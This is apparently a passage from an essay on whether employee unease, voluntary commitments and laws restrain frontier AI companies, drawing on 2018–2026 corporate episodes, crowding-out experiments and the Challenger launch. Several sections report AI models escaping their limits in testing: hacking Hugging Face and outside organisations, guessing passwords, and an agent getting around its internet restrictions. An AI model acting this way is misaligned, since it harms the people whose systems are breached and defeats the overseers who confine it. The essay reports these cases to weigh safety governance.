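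Time could also have opposing effects. Guilt that fades within one experiment may have little effect on a career, unless new incidents keep reviving it. The effect was stronger among people who repeated the group experiment, which suggests that people can learn from experience how little their refusal achieves. At a company, though, someone can also learn that an odd test result sometimes leads to a serious fault, which would make her more careful.

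AI developers also choose their jobs, unlike participants whom experimenters assign to groups. People with the strongest objections to AI may never apply to a frontier company, or may leave within a year. The staff who remain could be less troubled than average, or better at living with their doubts. An experiment with students cannot detect this selection.

The evidence from working life deserves more weight because the studies of guilt-prone employees cover real jobs and the disclosure laws affected doctors' real income. This evidence suggests that guilt-prone people are somewhat more honest in ordinary work, and that disclosure alone does not reliably deal with large conflicts of interest. The finding about decisive choices comes from a laboratory, but it probably applies at work too because it follows from a plain fact about groups, though the size of the effect at a company is unknown.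 Moral licensing is too uncertain to count for much against a worried executive.

### A field study

A better test would follow real decisions at several frontier AI companies for about three years. Outside researchers would measure each employee's guilt proneness at the start, then ask employees about their unease every month without showing managers the answers. Major launches are too rare to compare, so the study would use routine decisions, such as whether to release a new feature or sign off on a set of tests.

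The researchers would randomly assign each decision to one of four kinds of meeting:

| | Majority decides | Any member can require another week of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | Group A | Group B |
| Everyone first states their worries aloud | Group C | Group D |

The researchers would measure care by planting harmless but suspicious results in some of the test reports. Someone outside the team would know about them and remove them before any release. A careful team should investigate the planted results but not delay products that have clean reports. If the study counted those delays as care, it would reward people for being nervous about everything.

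If stating worries aloud makes people feel they have done enough, groups C and D should investigate fewer planted results than groups A and B. If guilt is a safeguard, teams with more guilt-prone members should investigate more of them in every kind of meeting. If guilt-prone members make a difference only in groups B and D, proneness to guilt improves decisions only when one person's objection is enough to require more tests. Comparing the first months with the last would show whether any benefit fades.

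The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² decisions in each group. That is about 165 if *d* is 0.31, but about 700 if it is 0.15, and more if the same teams take part repeatedly. Companies that already listen to their staff might also be the most willing to join. Even a successful study would not show how people behave when they think a model could kill everyone, because companies make too few such decisions to randomise.

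## What changed when unease met commercial pressure at AI companies

No company has run a study like that, so the nearest evidence comes from decisions AI companies made when the unease of their staff or leaders conflicted with commercial interests. Ten such decisions since 2018 are publicly documented well enough to compare. They are not a representative sample, because companies announce their cautious decisions and employees leak the reckless ones, while a launch that a nervous manager delayed leaves no public record.

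Unease is a likely cause of a decision if the company did roughly what uneasy people had asked for, soon after they asked and at some disadvantage to itself, when no hack, law or rival gave it another reason to. If one of those did, a company without that unease might have done the same. The last column of the table applies this test. For 2026 decisions, the column before it shows where things stood at the end of November.

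| Episode | Who was uneasy, and what they wanted | What the company did | What else was pressing | What still bound it a year later | Part played by unease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | About 3,000 employees: no drone contract, no weapons | Let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons | Bad publicity | Its AI Principles, with the weapons pledge | Plausible cause |
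| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Its chief executive: more testing | Held the model back | Very little | Nothing; Claude was on sale | Plausible cause |
| OpenAI's computing promise, 2023 | Safety researchers: a fifth of its computing power | Made the promise and reportedly did not keep it | Demand for its products | Nothing; the team no longer existed | Plausible cause of the promise only |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 | Its leaders: a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind | Made the promise, then removed it in 2026 | Rivals, and no federal law | The promise | Plausible cause of the promise; only accompanied its removal |
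| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff: solidarity with Anthropic | Signed, with three "red lines" | Government pressure | The red lines, on OpenAI's account | Impossible to separate |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | More than 1,000 staff and executives: government help with pacing | Executives signed, but no company bound itself | Hacks, planned share sales, Chinese rivals | Nothing | Caused the letter, but no known company decision |
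| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Staff and leaders: time for better controls | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work | Hacks by their own models | Controls that they can change | Only accompanied |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers: caution about the launch | Stopped the launch | A new incident the week before | No public rule | Plausible cause |
| Pachocki's shared limits, November 2026 | OpenAI's chief scientist: limits for every developer | Published its own figures | A rival's competing plan | Nothing yet | Plausible cause of the disclosure |
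| Anthropic's training delay, autumn 2026 | Leaders and many staff: a slower pace | Delayed training and moved staff to safety | Hacks, a share sale, the risk of theft | A 14-day wait that it can drop | Impossible to separate |

### Google's weapons pledge

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the company's part in the project and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology.

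The employees who objected got most of what they wanted. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the military drone contract when it expired the following year. It then published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke accepted international norms, but it did not promise to stop working for the military. No law required these changes, and the drone work was legal. About a dozen employees had resigned, and Google could not easily replace people with their skills, so ignoring the remaining objectors might have been expensive.

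In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so the principles may have made it easier to give up a contract it was unlikely to win.

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, call the Maven protest "successful yet isolated." They interviewed 21 people in Australia who built AI in companies, government and universities. The interviewees accepted some responsibility for what their systems did, but passed much of it to the powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, to the users, and to systems that changed after release. The Maven protesters had an easier target than people who are uneasy about the speed of the whole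 AI industry, because they opposed a single company's contract, which one man could end.

In February 2025, Google dropped its weapons pledge, which was less than seven years old, by deleting the list of uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By then Google's staff had less power to object. The company had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired dozens of people who had protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees had turned their unease into a written rule in 2018, but only Google could enforce that rule, and the company could remove it without anyone's permission.

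### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date," to be used over four years.

OpenAI's promise to the team was smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023 is a fixed amount. If the company's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 percent of it. OpenAI also published no schedule or accounts, so outsiders could not check how much the team received.

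Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20 percent. Several of these people gave the same account, though they had reason to be bitter.

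The researchers' worry probably led to the promise, since Sutskever was senior and visibly concerned about the long-term danger. The promise also helped OpenAI recruit. But once ChatGPT became popular, every processor the team used could instead have served customers or trained the next product, and people outside the team had to choose between those uses.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had successfully used their collective influence, but to defend a chief executive rather than to ask for caution. The board had given them almost no explanation for the dismissal. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's survival, so their demand aligned with commercial interest.

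### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Dario Amodei's decision to delay the first Claude may be the clearest case of unease changing what an AI company did. Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had finished training the model in the summer of 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei was worried enough about the consequences to hold it back for more safety tests, partly because he did not want to start a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started one. By TIME's account, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, though he admitted it was "not totally clear-cut."

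No hack, regulator or public campaign had pushed him. But he didn't know ChatGPT was coming, so he did not knowingly give up billions. The main account of his motives is his own, and the company had few customers and no public shareholders to disappoint.

In September 2023 Anthropic replaced this kind of personal judgment with a written commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sorted models into levels of danger and promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind the level its models had reached. Amodei hoped, according to TIME, that rivals would feel pressure to make similar commitments and that binding regulation would eventually follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. Under its own policy, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make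 a biological weapon.

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports the company's argument that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

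Karnofsky (2024) had already defended such changes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, which compares the companies' early commitments to a "minimum viable product," a rough first version released to find out what is wrong with it. Nobody yet knows how to manage the risks of AI as engineers manage those of nuclear power, and research alone could take decades to get there. He therefore expects companies to revise their commitments often, and suggests that critics watch how often they do so and whether they settle the questions they had left open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he is not a neutral judge of this case, but the standard he proposes is reasonable.

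By that standard, the trouble with version 3.0 is that it dropped the promise to stop. Anthropic already had less cautious rivals in September 2023, and it could have foreseen then that stopping alone would help them. It could not have known whether those rivals would bind themselves too, or whether Congress would act. By 2026 the United States still had no federal law on AI models. The company can fairly argue that it made the promise in the hope that others would follow, and that they didn't. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one when its competitors were close and its models were valuable.

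Anthropic's leaders were still worried about AI when the company changed its policy in 2026. Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology* a month earlier. Someone who fears AI can conclude that the company must promise to stop, or that it must never let a careless rival get ahead, and Anthropic's leaders reached each conclusion at a different time. Their unease therefore doesn't explain the change, and competition and the lack of a law are better explanations.

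### Standing together against the Department of War

Anthropic did hold to two other limits that month. It refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to punish the company.

Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter in support of their competitor. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, as quoted by the blogger Reece. They added that the tactic could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. A company that expects its competitors to accept the government's terms would only lose the contract by refusing. But if every company knows that the others will refuse too, the government has to change its terms or do without the best models.

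The solidarity did not last. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon to supply AI for classified work. OpenAI (2026) listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

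OpenAI's staff may have influenced the red lines, which cover the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's leaders may also have already held these views, or wanted to avoid looking worse than Anthropic. No public evidence distinguishes between these explanations. The staff clearly failed to get a joint refusal.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for the view that unease is a safeguard. It gave up government business to keep a limit it had set, while a rival signed a deal. The refusal also improved its reputation, which matters to a company that depends on trust, but Anthropic could hardly have known in advance that this gain would outweigh the lost business.

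### Asking the government to slow everyone down

The open letter of late July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier," asked less of the companies, because it addressed the US government and called for an international effort. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of capability. The group thinks pacing might best start with American regulation, since an international agreement could take longer.

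Google's employees wrote against their chief executive in 2018, but in 2026 Amodei signed the letter along with his staff, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Executives could sign easily because the letter required nothing of any company until a government acted. It also came about ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which may have influenced its timing.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project according to The Irish Times, set out in September to hold AI companies to their safety commitments. Its founders had seen such commitments fail when they relied on the goodwill of executives. No company decision since then can be traced to the coalition, although two and a half months is a short time to judge it.

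Both efforts met the same obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese companies had competitive models. Two people with knowledge of the matter also told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause. Competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, so it could block the slowdown that uneasy staff and some of their leaders wanted.

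Amodei tried to deal with this in his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier," which proposed three stages. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises them as independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement that includes China. Anthropic committed to the first stage at once, and Altman followed. The other stages depended on governments, which were unwilling. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins," while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

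Alberto also points out that the essay suited Amodei's position well. The hacks had made the danger real to the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could keep their lead in a general slowdown. Recommending a slowdown is usually easiest for the leading company, though that does not make Amodei insincere.

### Pauses after the hacks

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI called the event "unprecedented." In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It later said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

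Staff at both companies were uneasy at the time, but the incidents are enough to explain these pauses. Managers with no moral concerns would also have paused after them. The companies resumed when they judged their own controls good enough, so the pauses improved security but did not establish a rule about when to stop.

Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in a test in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. The scale was close to that of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic had been more open about its worries and was also more forthcoming about its cases, as the safeguard view predicts. But one pair of companies is not much evidence, and Anthropic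 had the advantage of seeing how the public had reacted to OpenAI.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models use tools in response. Eight days later, news came that the company was stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

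KTVU attributes that decision to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against unauthorised behaviour. This is the closest real case to the researcher with the odd test results, because people close to a model objected to its launch and the launch stopped. It meets most of the test for unease as a cause, since the decision matched the objection and meant giving up a product. The incident a week earlier must have made executives more willing to listen. The researchers' concern also rested on what the model had done in tests, so it would have been a good argument even from someone who felt no unease.

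The decision applied to one launch. OpenAI's November figures include a later model, GPT-6.2, and a stronger internal one, so the company still had more capable systems within two months.

### Pachocki's limits

Pachocki had described his fears in an essay on 6 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values of the people responsible for it.) Like Altman, he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI then promised to seek international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop," even if models improved more slowly as a result.

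On 22 November he made a more concrete proposal, which Altman backed. Developers would commit to common limits on how capable their models could become, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. His example was a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he thought this urgent because, as soon as 2027, AI could help produce fundamental advances in training that outpace progress in safety.

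He wanted to measure capability mainly by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Raising *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the figures OpenAI published from its own computer code. The last column converts them to probabilities, on the usual assumption that the logarithm is natural.

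| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.8 | Above 45% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The differences in score look small next to what the models could do, which is one reason to be wary of setting a limit on this scale. Mowshowitz makes two more objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. First, perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly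 all of that progress. Second, companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another. Pachocki listed most of these weaknesses himself.

Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found that his essay did not specify where the first limit should be or when it would take effect, so OpenAI has not yet accepted a constraint. It also found no public answer from any other developer.

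Publishing the figures was still a real step. Pachocki admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but argued that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. No incident or law required him to reveal them. OpenAI had a reason to answer Amodei's plan with its own, but the worry Pachocki had expressed for months is the simplest explanation for why he disclosed figures his company would normally keep secret.

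### Six weeks at Anthropic

Amodei published a second essay on pacing on 30 November, less than a week after Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

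Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and saw it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

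Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in starting one training run "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even a company that stopped all work for six weeks, which Anthropic did not, would achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what had previously taken it 92.

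Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Uneasy staff could provide that check, but only if someone were willing to risk their job.

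*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, found better evidence in Anthropic's filing for its share sale. The filing, dated 26 October, had already disclosed that the company "recently" chose to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month." It listed the delay among the risks to investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to competitors. The newsletter accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk, rather than anyone's conscience, is the strongest reason to believe Anthropic.

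Anthropic made its decision before the end of October, so it cannot have been responding to the staff fears that Mills reported in November or to its first days on the stock market. Coxon's resignation, employees' demands in September or Amodei's own worries could have prompted the decision, but so could the summer's hacks, equally. Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, but the hacks had already changed views of what good security required. Better protection for the weights also guards the company's most valuable property, so a chief executive who cared only about profit might have approved part of the plan.

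Another explanation is that the delay had become less of a competitive risk, though Anthropic's unease may not have changed. A second reader on the same forum suggested that Anthropic had less to fear from China, because it and OpenAI had made their models harder for Chinese companies to copy, and that OpenAI had slowed down as well. If so, Anthropic's February argument against stopping alone was weaker by the autumn.

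Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared. But according to the newsletter, a provider of stock indexes was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced many funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

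The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, because it takes experienced people away from making models more capable, and they would notice if their new jobs were not real. The promise of outside evaluators has had mixed results. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed employees, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full "employee-like access" that Amodei first promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

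Amodei wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a power to block training or release when a model's safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. He wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. The speed limit would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long, and it does not apply to alignment, security or other research that Anthropic itself classifies as safety research.

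### Google's releases

In September, Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Google then released new models throughout the autumn. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, as Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Neon replaced a model that Google had introduced only at the start of October. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises the model's speed, price and third place on a widely used index of AI capability.

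Launches alone do not show that Amodei's worry had more effect than Hassabis's, because Anthropic released two models just over a week before Google released Neon. Google also reported its lowest rate of fabricated answers yet in internal tests, and planned to restrict a version of Neon for cybersecurity to trusted defenders. But Anthropic announced a delay in training, which is likely to produce the next large increase in capability, and Google did not announce one with Neon. Google has supported pacing, but outsiders cannot see its training schedule, so they cannot tell whether it slowed down without announcing it or has so far given up nothing.

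## Whether binding rules replace conscience or depend on it

If governments pass the laws that some AI executives now ask for, a developer who used to wonder whether a launch was right may ask only whether it is legal. Economists and psychologists call it crowding out when a rule, payment or penalty weakens a moral motive for the same behaviour. But others think conscience can rarely stop a launch without a rule to support it, because the people who feel uneasy usually lack both proof and authority.

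### A price for being late

The best-known test of crowding out took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini first counted late arrivals for four weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for parents at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine.

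The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high when they no longer had to.

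Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said they could not rule out either. The first does not involve conscience. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that the principal would lose patience and expel their child. Once she introduced a small fine, they concluded that she would do nothing worse. In the second, parents had felt that they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness. The fine turned the teacher's extra time into a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

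Only the second explanation describes crowding out, but both are a warning to anyone drafting a law on AI. A company with no conscience might still hold back because it does not know how the public or the courts would respond to a disaster, and a small fixed penalty could reassure it.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, examined how sanctions affect the way people understand such a choice. Later researchers have reused their scenario, in which a plant manager decides how much to run pollution equipment that is expensive to operate but protects people's health. In two of their three studies, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. In the second, the sanctions also led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Someone who sees it as a business decision will compare the penalty with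 the savings, and a weak penalty will be smaller than the savings.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. If the penalty were the only consequence, a company could easily choose to break the law and pay.

### Penalties that worked

Fining late parents has had the intended result elsewhere. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced a penalty at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell by roughly 40 percent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town consulted parents first and justified the penalty by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by its expense. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude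 a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features, but the town adopted them all together, so nobody can tell which mattered. They also compared one year with the next, a weaker design than the random assignment in Haifa.

In online surveys, people asked to imagine the day-care case also tend to say that a fine would make them more punctual, though they might act differently.

Fines can crowd out some people's moral motivation even when average compliance stays the same. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Participants faced either no fine, a low fine, or a fine proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because a fine paid to the partner made people who cared about others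 less likely to do the task and more selfish people more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others complied more. They could no longer tell themselves that they had compensated the partner, so the payment felt like a punishment.

This result matters for companies that hire people for their conscience, because a fine that makes a careless developer behave better could make a conscientious one behave worse, particularly if paying it seems to make up for the wrong.

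Requiring an admission of fault may also keep managers from treating a penalty as a price, according to *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016). Sooy gave 480 participants either the pollution scenario or one about disclosing bad news to investors, and varied the penalty they could expect. When the penalty fell on the manager personally, participants were more likely to see the choice as an ethical one if they would also have to admit fault. Those who saw it that way obeyed more often and were more willing to do more than the minimum. If a regulator lets AI companies settle without admitting fault, its penalties may therefore carry less moral force.

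Evidence from American industry shows that a rule's enforcement matters as much as its wording. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant because they expected the regulator to act. *Certainty of Punishment*, which examined wastewater from chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found that making punishment more certain or more severe could backfire where enforcement was weak.

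Crowding out is better established than moral licensing, but it doesn't always happen. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* records a successful 2024 replication of one crowding-out experiment. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the research, concludes that early studies often found the effect, while later work shows that incentives to do good succeed in many cases. The risk seems greatest with small, flat penalties that people can pay and forget. A company can't pay to ignore a veto, but a team may still pass the required tests and then stop looking for other faults.

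### Binding oneself before the temptation

Philosophers and economists use the term "precommitment" for binding oneself before a temptation arrives. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. An AI company precommits if it decides in spring which test results will stop an autumn launch, before it has promised customers a date.

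Suppose that delaying a launch would cost a company *L*, and that releasing the model now would cause expected harm *H*. When its managers are calm, they would delay if *H* > *L*. On the night before the launch, the delay feels *k* times as expensive as it is, so they delay only if *H* > *kL*. A rule made in advance changes the decision only when:

*L* < *H* < *kL*

If a delay costs $20 million but pressure makes it feel like $60 million to managers, the rule matters when the expected harm from launching is between those amounts. Below $20 million the company should launch, and above $60 million the managers would stop even without the rule.

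Precommitment can also go wrong in this model. The managers may be reluctant to delay because they have learned something since spring, for example that the test is faulty. An unchangeable rule would then force a pointless delay, but the rule would not bind the managers if they could change it overnight. A reasonable compromise is to let someone else approve exceptions, or to make changes take effect only after the current launch.

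People sometimes choose to be bound. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. Only 28 percent accepted, but after a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. The bank held the money, so customers could not simply take it out early if they changed their minds. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy, however, can release itself from its promises, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

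### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger planned for the next morning. The boosters came in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal a joint in the first moments after ignition. A year earlier, after the coldest launch so far, they had found soot that had blown past one of the rings. The joints had been at about 53°F (12°C) that day, and the forecast for Challenger's launch implied about 30°F (−1°C).

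In a conference call with NASA managers, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. When the managers asked for proof, Thiokol's engineers had none. No shuttle had flown in such cold, and soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness."

The records held stronger evidence than the engineers presented. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters had been recovered, seven showed heat damage or soot in these joints. They included all four flights with joints below 65°F (18°C), but only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven is:

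C(19, 3) / C(23, 7) = 969 / 245,157 ≈ 1 in 253

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flights from *n*. The figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. But it would have been a much better argument than the one the engineers put together in a few hours.

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. One of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. Challenger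 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Before other launches, contractors had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. The evidence was too weak to prove either, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

NASA's rules did not prevent the Challenger launch. The launch criteria allowed air temperatures down to 31°F, and the air was at 36°F (2°C) at liftoff. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued that the company had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. NASA's managers took that limit to apply to the propellant, which was warmer than the joints. In July 1985 NASA had also placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, but Mulloy could waive it and did so for every flight that followed.

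A better rule would have forbidden a launch with the joints colder than on any previous flight or successful test, unless the engineers certified that it was safe and someone outside the shuttle programme agreed. Boisjoly would then have needed to show only that the joints would be too cold. Mulloy complained that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent new criteria. He had a point, but NASA should have set the limit a year earlier, when the sooty joint was found.

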